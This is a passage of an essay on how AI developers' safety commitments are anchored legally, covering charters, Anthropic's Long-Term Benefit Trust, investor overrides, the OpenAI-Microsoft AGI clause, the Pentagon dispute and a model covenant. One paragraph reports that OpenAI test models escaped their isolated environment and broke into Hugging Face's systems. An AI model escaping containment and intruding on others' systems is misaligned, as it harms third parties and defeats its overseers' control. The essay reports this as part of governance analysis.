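Public benefit corporation status is also not hard to drop. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2016) required two-thirds of the voting shares to approve giving it up. Delaware removed that rule in 2020, so an ordinary charter amendment is now enough unless the company's charter requires more.

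### One promise in four places

Suppose a Delaware AI company wants to promise not to release a model without an outside evaluation of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The legal effect of the promise depends on which document the company puts it in.

| Where the promise is | Is it valid? | Who can undo it? | Who can sue over a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Managers or the board, whichever controls the policy | Normally nobody, though a state may penalize a breach |
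| Board resolution | Yes, but it cannot bind a later board | A majority of the board | In practice, almost nobody |
| Stockholder agreement | Yes, if the charter could lawfully include it | The company and the stockholder who signed, together | That stockholder |
| Charter | Yes | The board plus a majority of voting shares, or more if the charter requires it | Stockholders |

A large developer's published safety policy binds it slightly more than it did in 2023, because a California law, SB 53, now penalizes large developers that breach their own published frameworks. But a company can choose which promises to put in the framework that the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, written to satisfy this law and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework, which provides for third-party evaluations. The new framework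 says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The commitment to third-party evaluations is therefore in the document that is harder to enforce.

A board resolution gives managers a clear instruction. But boards rarely publish their resolutions, so directors could repeal one without anyone outside the company noticing. A resolution may therefore be easier to weaken later than a public policy.

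In a stockholder agreement, the choice of stockholder matters most. A venture capital fund that will profit from a model's release has a strong incentive to waive the company's commitment to test it first. A safety charity would be less willing to do so, and it could qualify as a stockholder by buying a single share. But if the company skipped the test, the charity might recover no damages because it would have lost no money. The contract should therefore expressly entitle it to a court order blocking the release.

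The charter gives the strongest protection, so a badly worded term there does the most damage. Tests for dangerous abilities go out of date within months, and a listed company would need a stockholder vote to replace a test written into its charter. Delaware law lets a charter term depend on outside facts, including another body's decisions, if the charter spells out how. The company could therefore promise not to release a model until it has passed the current test set by a named institute. The duty would stay fixed while the institute updated the test, but the institute would gain considerable power over the company. Such a term is far easier to adopt early, when a handful of stockholders can sign a consent form, than after thousands of investors have bought shares.

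A charter term still leaves enforcement to stockholders, most of whom stand to gain from a quick release. To change that, the company would have to give shares, or special rights attached to shares, to someone with a different motive.

### OpenAI's charter term

OpenAI has come closest to the charter route. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The new charter replaces the balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) and her California counterpart secured this term as a condition of not opposing the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes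 the term as consistent with section 141(a), the provision under which Quickturn's directors lost when they tried to restrict a future board without using the charter.

OpenAI's term restricts the reasons directors may act on, but not what they decide. A director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model early can vote to release it, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the real motive was revenue. "No release without test X" would be much easier to enforce, because a judge could check whether the test had taken place. But OpenAI's term cannot go out of date as a named test can, and it covers dangers nobody has thought of yet.

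OpenAI's best-known promise to hold back is in a 2018 statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. The company pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The attorneys general made the new corporation adopt the statement as its guiding principles, but the pledge is not in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain welcomed the adoption but explained that the pledge would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate.

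There is little evidence of how the safety term works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and met no pushback. That is encouraging, but the committee's right to approve or block the company's actions comes from a separate, unpublished contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI has not disclosed which decisions it regards as involving "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how much either the contract or the charter term covers.

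In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity with the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, three days after the models had crashed an internal server. The group rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the charter term. It seems fair to raise the question, but the term governs directors, and the public does not know whether any of these decisions reached them. A promise about releases would not have helped either, since the models were still in testing.

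The term is in Article III of the charter, and while the nonprofit keeps its special class of shares, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend any part of that article. Nobody had amended the charter by September 2026. At that time, however, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly everyone deciding whether to approve a proposal to weaken the term would already have had a vote on whether to make it.

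## Independent trustees and special shares

Ordinary stockholders normally elect a company's directors. But a company can create a separate class of shares with the right to elect some of them, and give those shares to independent trustees, who have no financial stake and hold this power to protect the company's mission. If the trustees choose a majority of the board, the board cannot weaken the safety framework without the vote of at least one director they picked.

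The power to elect and remove directors gives trustees less control over a safety policy than a veto over changes to it. With a veto, trustees could stop a weakening as soon as the board proposed it. Without one, they must rely on having chosen directors who will vote against it. If the directors approve the weakening, the trustees can replace them with people who will restore the old text, but by then the company may have released a model under the weaker policy.

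Suppose trustees choose four of seven directors, and the other three all want to drop a pause pledge. Under simple majority rule, those three need only one more vote. If each of the trustees' four directors independently has a 30 percent chance of agreeing, the change passes about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if it needs six votes. Real directors influence one another, which narrows the gap, but a trustee-chosen majority still protects a pledge much better when weakening it requires a supermajority.

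### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has the best-known arrangement of this kind among AI developers. It included a forerunner in its investment documents in 2021 and set up the current Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic explained that year that only the Trust holds Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove a growing number of directors. The number was to start at one of five and reach a majority within four years. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to present as an example.

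Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*. Its trustees must use their powers to see that the company balances profit against its public mission, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the details as the company's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company may refuse in order to protect customer confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps. According to loops (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then try to stop the transfer through their directors.

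Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The original five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, but both have since left. By late October 2026 there were four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Before the astrophysicist joined, Kingston, a professor of business ethics, observed that the trustees seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) similarly describes the trustees as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

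The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had been a trustee for about seven months. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but trustees who may later want a job at the company are not fully independent of its managers, even if they own no shares. A rule against joining the company for some years after leaving the Trust would be a simple way to deal with this.

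The Trust has also been slow to use its power. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the 2024 charter, AI Lab Watch calculated that the Trust would gain the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024. According to Kingston, Anthropic announced a Trust-appointed majority only on 14 April 2026, about 17 months later, when the board had grown to seven. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, stepped down on 22 May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to the post by loops, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. The Trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to for at least four and a half months. Outsiders also had to work out by elimination that the Trust had chosen another director, Chris Liddell, because Anthropic did not mention this when it announced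 his appointment.

### The share classes after the listing

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company had five classes of stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors, sets out the main rights of each.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
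| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders outvote everyone else combined in the general vote, which decides most stockholder business and elects three of the seven directors. The Trust elects the other four. But Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter partly written by a bot, reports that filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval. If so, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

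The co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. Without a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, which in effect lets ordinary stockholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1 percent, and that the share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or committing misconduct or the like, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report.

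Class T has no expiry date, so the trustees' relative power should grow as founders leave. After Class F ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting.

None of these shares gives the trustees a vote on the safety framework. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. They can only advise and choose directors, who have the same balancing duty as directors of any public benefit corporation.

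### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Anthropic included what it called "failsafe" provisions so that it could repair the Trust if the experiment went wrong. These allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

AI Lab Watch found the thresholds for changing the Trust's powers in Anthropic's 2024 charter. Until November 2025, holders of 75 percent of the general voting power could approve a change; after that, it took 85 percent. Each period also had a second route, which from November 2025 required 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, half of the earliest investors' preferred stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. Any such change also needed the votes of three-quarters of the board. On a board of seven that means six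 votes, so the three directors the Trust had not chosen would have needed the support of three of the four it had chosen. Anthropic never gave its pause pledge this kind of supermajority protection.

The charter had changed by September 2026, and loops found no provision in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' agreement. The post concluded that any route for dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published at the time. A charter that looks well protected can therefore mislead readers if a private agreement contains an easier way to remove the protections.

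Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, a further change that came with the listing. This fits the existence of Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and vote only on a few matters. How much protection remains depends on how large a majority of employees the rule requires and whether each employee has one vote or senior staff have more.

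Under the old 85 percent rule, the new Class F share would have let the founders block any override, but to pass one they would have needed about 70 percent of the Class A vote in addition to their own 50.1 percent. If Mowshowitz is right, they can now get the support they need from their own staff instead. The new arrangement makes the Trust safer from outside investors, who cannot remove it unless the founders agree. It offers much less protection against a weakening that the founders themselves want, and Anthropic's leaders, rather than its investors, proposed the most important weakening so far.

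Employees could still be a real check, since many joined Anthropic because of its safety promises. But most also depend on the company for their pay, and many own its stock. An employee vote would protect a safety commitment best if staff could vote in secret and had time to hear the trustees' side first.

### The Trust and the pause pledge

When Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, its rules required the board to consult the Trust. There is no public account of what the trustees advised or how the directors they had chosen voted. Those directors became a majority only seven weeks later, so the Trust could not have blocked the change through them alone. But if AI Lab Watch read the charter correctly, the trustees had been entitled to choose a majority for more than a year and could have done so before the pledge was dropped.

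After 14 April the Trust's directors had the votes to restore the pledge, but the board did not restore it, probably because enough of them agreed with the change. The trustees' duty is to make the company balance its mission against its investors' interests, and the company argued that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it paused alone. A trustee could reasonably accept that argument in good faith and choose not to have the pledge restored.

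General-purpose trustees are limited in how well they can protect a specific promise, because their job is to protect a mission, and people who share a mission often disagree about whether a given rule serves it. A company that wants someone to defend a particular duty has to assign that person the job and give them the power to block changes that would weaken it.

It would also help to know when the trustees disagree. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, so the trustees already have a place to address the public. They could use it to publish their advice on each weakening of the safety framework, along with any dissent. This would require no change to the charter and would make it more awkward for a board to consult trustees and then ignore them.

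### Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how this arrangement ended. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades, but in 2021 the independent board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

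American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and the company's market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the following months. The ice cream dispute was one cause, and another was Unilever's unpopular attempt in those months to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream, which they had tried to prevent. It later dismissed the brand's chief executive and in 2025 spun off its whole ice cream business.

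One reading of this case is that the independent directors had too much power, because they could impose large losses on a parent company that could not easily remove them. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a mission-driven subsidiary with a single owner is dangerously exposed to that owner. Both readings fit, because the directors had enough authority to start the fight, but Unilever still owned the business and could sell the disputed part. Trustees who can block a decision therefore need to consider what the company can do instead.

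In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and investors had no vote that could remove board members. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, and the board reinstated Altman within days. The board members most concerned with safety left, and some leading safety researchers later left too.

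OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run an AI company without its staff. The board needed their support and had given them little explanation for the dismissal. Anthropic's founders could probably count on similar loyalty from staff. If Anthropic's trustees replace directors to stop a release, their legal rights will matter less than whether the engineers keep working. Trustees are therefore in a stronger position when they defend a published promise that employees already know about than when they ask staff to trust their judgment of an executive.

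### Fried and Reiter's case for an investor override

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that guardians of this kind risk "double trouble", harming investors and bringing about the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to leave a territory and ended up with permanent sales there. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run the company safely, but their actions left him in charge with fewer safety-minded people around him.

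In Fried and Reiter's view, it is dangerous for a company to take billions from investors who want profit and then let self-appointed people decide how much of that profit to give up. If investors have no orderly way to remove those people, a serious disagreement leads to actions such as boycotts, mass resignations or a sale. An investor override, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", should prevent this. Trustees who know that a supermajority can dismiss them will push for what they can get but stop before they provoke a revolt. Fried told Gioino that this is why he thinks Anthropic's structure is workable, although nobody has tested it under pressure. Gioino adds that the Trust is weaker than OpenAI's foundation, because it chooses only a majority of the directors and some decisions need a supermajority of the board.

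The paper's account of how the two boards failed is persuasive, but the evidence is thin. It counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians this kind of power over investors. One is Anthropic, and the other two are the failures, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, each known for a single public confrontation. If Ben & Jerry's directors won concessions in private during the first 20 years, that would count in their favor, but few people would have heard about it. It is also hard to know how OpenAI would have developed if its board had never acted.

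Fried and Reiter's count also leaves out foundation-owned companies, a large group with some of the same features. Charitable foundations control several of Denmark's biggest businesses, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 percent of that company's capital but about 77 percent of its votes, so other investors cannot remove it. Control that investors cannot revoke evidently need not end in disaster, since research led by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has found that foundation-owned companies change managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than comparable companies.

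But Danish foundations usually depend on dividends from the companies they control, so they have a strong interest in profit. In autumn 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the company's board, including its chair, after a dispute over how fast the company should respond to falling sales growth. This shows that a determined controller can change a board quickly and without any investor's permission, but not that trustees could do the same in order to give up revenue. A foundation and its fellow investors mostly want the same thing, whereas a safety trust is meant for cases where trustees and investors disagree.

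### Whether the override leaves anything to protect

Critics of Anthropic's structure accept much of Fried's description but draw the opposite conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complains that the company has never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. If trustees back down whenever investors object strongly enough, they will back down over a long and expensive pause, and the promise to pause is the one that most needs protecting. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, recommends giving the mission's guardians a right, written in terms a court could check, to block specific actions such as releasing a model that has crossed a defined risk threshold. It also warns that a veto is worth little if the company can remove whoever holds it.

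The Trust can still be useful despite an override. Assembling 85 percent of stockholders, or a large majority of employees, takes time and attracts attention, and many of them would not bother over a delay of a few weeks. Trustees could probably insist on a delay that investors merely resented, but not on one that the people holding the override were determined to end. Nobody knows how costly a pause those people would tolerate. Fried is most convincing on keeping the company intact, while the critics are most convincing on whether the company would be held to its promises.

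A company could partly address both concerns with an override that removes trustees immediately but delays any weakening of the promises they protect. Suppose the charter gave the trustees a veto over any weakening of the duty to pause. A supermajority of stockholders could dismiss them, but the duty would stay in force for twelve months afterward, whatever their successors decided. In the first section's example, a year-long pause would lose the company 30 units. Dismissing the trustees when the pause began would save none of that, so investors would have little reason to do it. They could still remove trustees who had become reckless, and a mistaken rule would last at most a year after the dismissal.

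## Safety terms in contracts with investors, lenders, customers and governments

An AI developer that borrows from a bank could promise in the loan agreement not to weaken its safety framework. A promise like this in a financing contract is called a *covenant*. The developer's board could still vote to weaken the framework, but doing so without the bank's agreement would break the contract, and the bank could claim a remedy such as early repayment. The bank could also choose not to enforce the promise, which is called a *waiver*.

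A contract gives a say to an outside party that neither the board nor the stockholders can dismiss. But banks, investors and customers sign contracts for their own reasons, which seldom include protecting the public from dangerous AI.

In the first section's numerical example, the company loses 30 units by pausing and 8 in reputation by rewriting its policy, so rewriting leaves it 22 units better off. Suppose it has promised a bank not to rewrite the policy, and the bank would lose 2 units from a rewrite because an accident that bankrupts the company would become slightly more likely. Courts normally set damages at the size of the victim's loss, so the company can break its promise, pay the bank 2 units and still be 20 ahead.

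Even under a court order forbidding the rewrite, which looks much stronger, the company can offer to buy a waiver from the other party. Any price between 2 and 22 units leaves both sides better off. The promise is safe only if the other party values it at more than 22 units or is not free to sell one.

### Lenders

A lender has reasons both to enforce a safety covenant and to waive it. It earns the same interest however well a new model sells, so it gains less than a stockholder from a risky release, and a disaster could wipe out its loan. But it needs the borrower to earn enough to repay, which a long pause under the covenant would threaten. The lender would probably enforce a pause if the borrower were financially healthy and waive it if the pause were about to ruin the borrower.

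Lenders and borrowers also change their contracts often. In *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) found that the parties to a large sample of loans from financial institutions to listed American companies renegotiated more than 90 percent of the long-term agreements before they were due to end. They often did so early on, usually because of new information about the borrower or changes in financial markets, and rarely because the borrower was in distress. Roberts (2015) found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, about once every nine months.

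Covenants can still affect how companies behave when lenders are willing to renegotiate them. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, found that companies cut investment sharply after breaching a financial covenant, because the breach gave lenders the power to demand concessions. A bank could likewise demand something in return for waiving a safety covenant, but it would most likely ask for a higher interest rate or more collateral rather than a safer model.

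Some lenders already offer *sustainability-linked debt*, whose interest rate rises if the borrower misses a stated target for the public good, such as a cut in its carbon emissions. The usual increase on a bond is about a quarter of a percentage point. On $10 billion of debt that is $25 million a year, and few developers would hold back a leading model to save that much.

In *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), Kölbel and Lambillon found that companies issuing sustainability-linked bonds often saved more from a lower initial interest rate than they could owe as a penalty for missing their targets. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022), by the World Bank economists ul Haq and Doumbia, describes how companies reduce the penalty further. Some set the target date so late that the higher rate applies only briefly, and some keep the right to repay the bond early.

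One advantage of sustainability-linked bonds is that the penalty for missing a target is automatic. The Italian power company Enel, which issued the first of these bonds in 2019, missed its emissions target for 2023 and had to pay a higher interest rate. No bondholder had to sue or prove a loss. An AI developer could accept a similar clause tied to a plain fact, such as whether an outside evaluator had tested a model before release, but the rate increase would have to be many times larger to change the developer's decision.

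### The artificial general intelligence clause

Investors usually profit when a company releases models sooner, so they have even less reason than lenders to insist on restraint. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside investor for years, included a term that restrained Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a term about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defined in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of the technology it developed before reaching AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI. In principle, this kept the most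 powerful models under the control of a nonprofit with a public mission.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was too vague for a deal worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report that the companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with a dollar figure, the parties could still have argued about how much a system was capable of earning. The test was also a poor measure of danger, since a model that helps people build weapons need not be profitable.

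OpenAI alone could decide to declare AGI, and Fortune (2025) describes this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. That worry was reasonable, because OpenAI could have used the contract's AGI clause to escape a commercial deal it no longer liked, even if no new danger had appeared.

But OpenAI also needed things from Microsoft. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed dropping the clause to attract more investment, according to Data Center Dynamics. In October 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

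Microsoft (2025) announced the resulting changes that month. A panel of independent experts would now verify any declaration of AGI, which made the trigger more trustworthy. But Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. A finding of AGI would therefore no longer keep the most powerful models from an investor, which had been its most important consequence. It could still end revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods.

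On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI in their contract and the process for verifying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They amended the contract again on 27 April. Under the amendment, OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause.

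The April talks reportedly arose from a commercial disagreement unrelated to safety. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted at a dispute but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Instead, Microsoft gave up its exclusive license, and OpenAI became free to use other clouds. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025.

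The clause lasted almost seven years in some form, but the two companies could always trade it away. Nobody outside the companies had a right to refuse the trade on the public's behalf, whatever protection the clause offered.

### Customers and the Pentagon

Business customers care about promises that protect them, such as keeping their data private or giving notice before withdrawing a model. A hospital might insist on tests of medical accuracy, but it has much less reason to ask for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. It may well also want the newest model quickly.

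Unlike most customers, governments are responsible for public safety. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that weakened its safety framework. In 2026, however, the United States government punished a developer for insisting on safety terms.

Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see how the military was using Claude, so it might never have found out if the military had ignored them.

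The limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

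On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published the version of its safety policy without the pause pledge, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could do no business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

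The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered permitted (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge thought the statute covered sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,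 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The contract let Anthropic refuse a change, so the Pentagon could not delete the two limits on its own. Anthropic kept them even though it expected the government's measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This is a counterexample to the view that AI companies always give up their safety promises when keeping them becomes expensive, though an imperfect one, because the government argued in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began.

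But the contract could not keep the Pentagon as a customer. Even Lin's ruling left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. The contract let Anthropic control how the military used Claude, at least on paper, but it did not apply to other companies' models.

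Even Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions became a problem. According to Pentagon official Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Michael later called this a demand for an "approval role" in military operations and cited it as one reason to consider the company a risk. A customer that may need an urgent exception will more easily accept written conditions for one than a requirement to call the supplier.

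A presidential memo in June 2026 required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. A developer that promised its other customers it would withdraw any model it found dangerous might therefore be unable to withdraw the military's copy.

### Who can sue

If neither party to a contract wants to enforce a safety promise, someone else must be able to enforce it. American law lets outsiders sue over a broken contract if the parties meant to give them an enforceable benefit, but not if they merely stood to gain. For example, people living near a laboratory may benefit from a loan agreement that requires safety testing, but they normally cannot sue over a missed test.

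An outsider with a right to sue over a promise in a contract can also lose that right. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, the original parties can usually change or cancel the promise until the outsider relies on it, sues over it or accepts it at their request, but they can give up that power in the contract. If OpenAI and Microsoft had named a safety organization as a beneficiary of the AGI clause and required its consent to any change, they could not have negotiated the clause away by themselves.

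Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that nobody wrote down as a covenant. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, argued that its leaders had betrayed a commitment to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

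OpenAI had denied that any founding agreement with Musk existed and argued that he had waited too long to sue. Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and he first sued in 2024. People who rely on a company's founding ideals are very vulnerable to both arguments. They often have only emails, speeches and a mission statement as evidence, and because a company can move away from its ideals gradually, it is hard to know when to sue. A covenant can fix the exact wording, name the person who may enforce it and require that this person be notified of each change, so that they know when the time limit for suing starts to run.

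Donors and founders might enforce a mission. State attorneys general can also do so for charities, and they have their own ways of making a company agree to terms.

### A model covenant

The following terms could go into a large loan or supply contract. They name a *guardian*, a nonprofit with expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer or its rivals.

1. **Core duty.** The developer will not train or release a model above a danger level listed in the schedule until the safeguards listed for that level are in place. It may freely change any part of its safety framework that does not weaken this duty.
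2. **Notice.** The developer will send the lender and the guardian the text of any change to its framework, with reasons, 90 days before the change takes effect.
3. **Consent.** A change that weakens the core duty requires the guardian's written consent. If the guardian and the developer disagree about whether a change does so, an arbitrator decides within 30 days, and the old text applies until then.
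4. **Remedy.** The guardian may seek a court order to stop training or a release that would breach the core duty. It does not have to prove a financial loss.
5. **Standing.** The guardian is an intended beneficiary of these terms. The lender cannot waive them, and the parties cannot amend or cancel them without the guardian's consent. The guardian may not accept anything of value for its consent. The terms last three years, even if the developer repays the loan sooner.

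If Anthropic had signed this covenant in 2025, with its pause pledge as the core duty, it would have had to notify the guardian by 26 November 2025 in order to publish version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. That was feasible, since a near-final draft existed by then. The guardian could then have refused consent, and Anthropic could not have bought a waiver from either the guardian or the lender. Anthropic could still have changed its testing schedule without asking anyone.

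Ninety days' notice would probably give the guardian enough time to get to court. Anthropic sued the government on 9 March 2026, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before the end of that month. A judge might move more slowly in a dispute about technical safeguards, but the guardian would at least learn of the change before it took effect.

The covenant would do less to stop a developer from weakening its commitment without changing the text. Under clause 1, a developer that did its own testing could keep concluding that its models were below the danger level, even as this became harder to show. The guardian would need access to the test results and preferably the right to choose an outside evaluator. Developers will resist this more than the other terms because it exposes their most valuable secrets.

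Clause 3 would help with an ambiguous change, such as Anthropic's July 2026 rewording of its threshold for automated AI research. But few arbitrators understand AI research well enough to judge such a change, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to.

The guardian may also block a change that would have made the world safer, for example if the developer's rivals really were about to overtake it with weaker safeguards. The guardian could accept the developer's argument and consent, but a cautious organization might refuse for fear of being blamed. A shorter term would limit the damage, but in the first section's example the developer is tempted after two years, so a one-year covenant would expire before it was needed.

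Under Delaware law, the developer's directors might still invoke their fiduciary duties to escape the covenant. Repeating the covenant's terms in a stockholder agreement with the guardian would strengthen it but would not remove that risk. The covenant would also need to cover affiliates and successors, so that the developer could not avoid it by moving a model to a company that had never signed. No wording would protect the covenant from a lawful government order, because a court will not hold a company to a contract that the law forbids it to perform.

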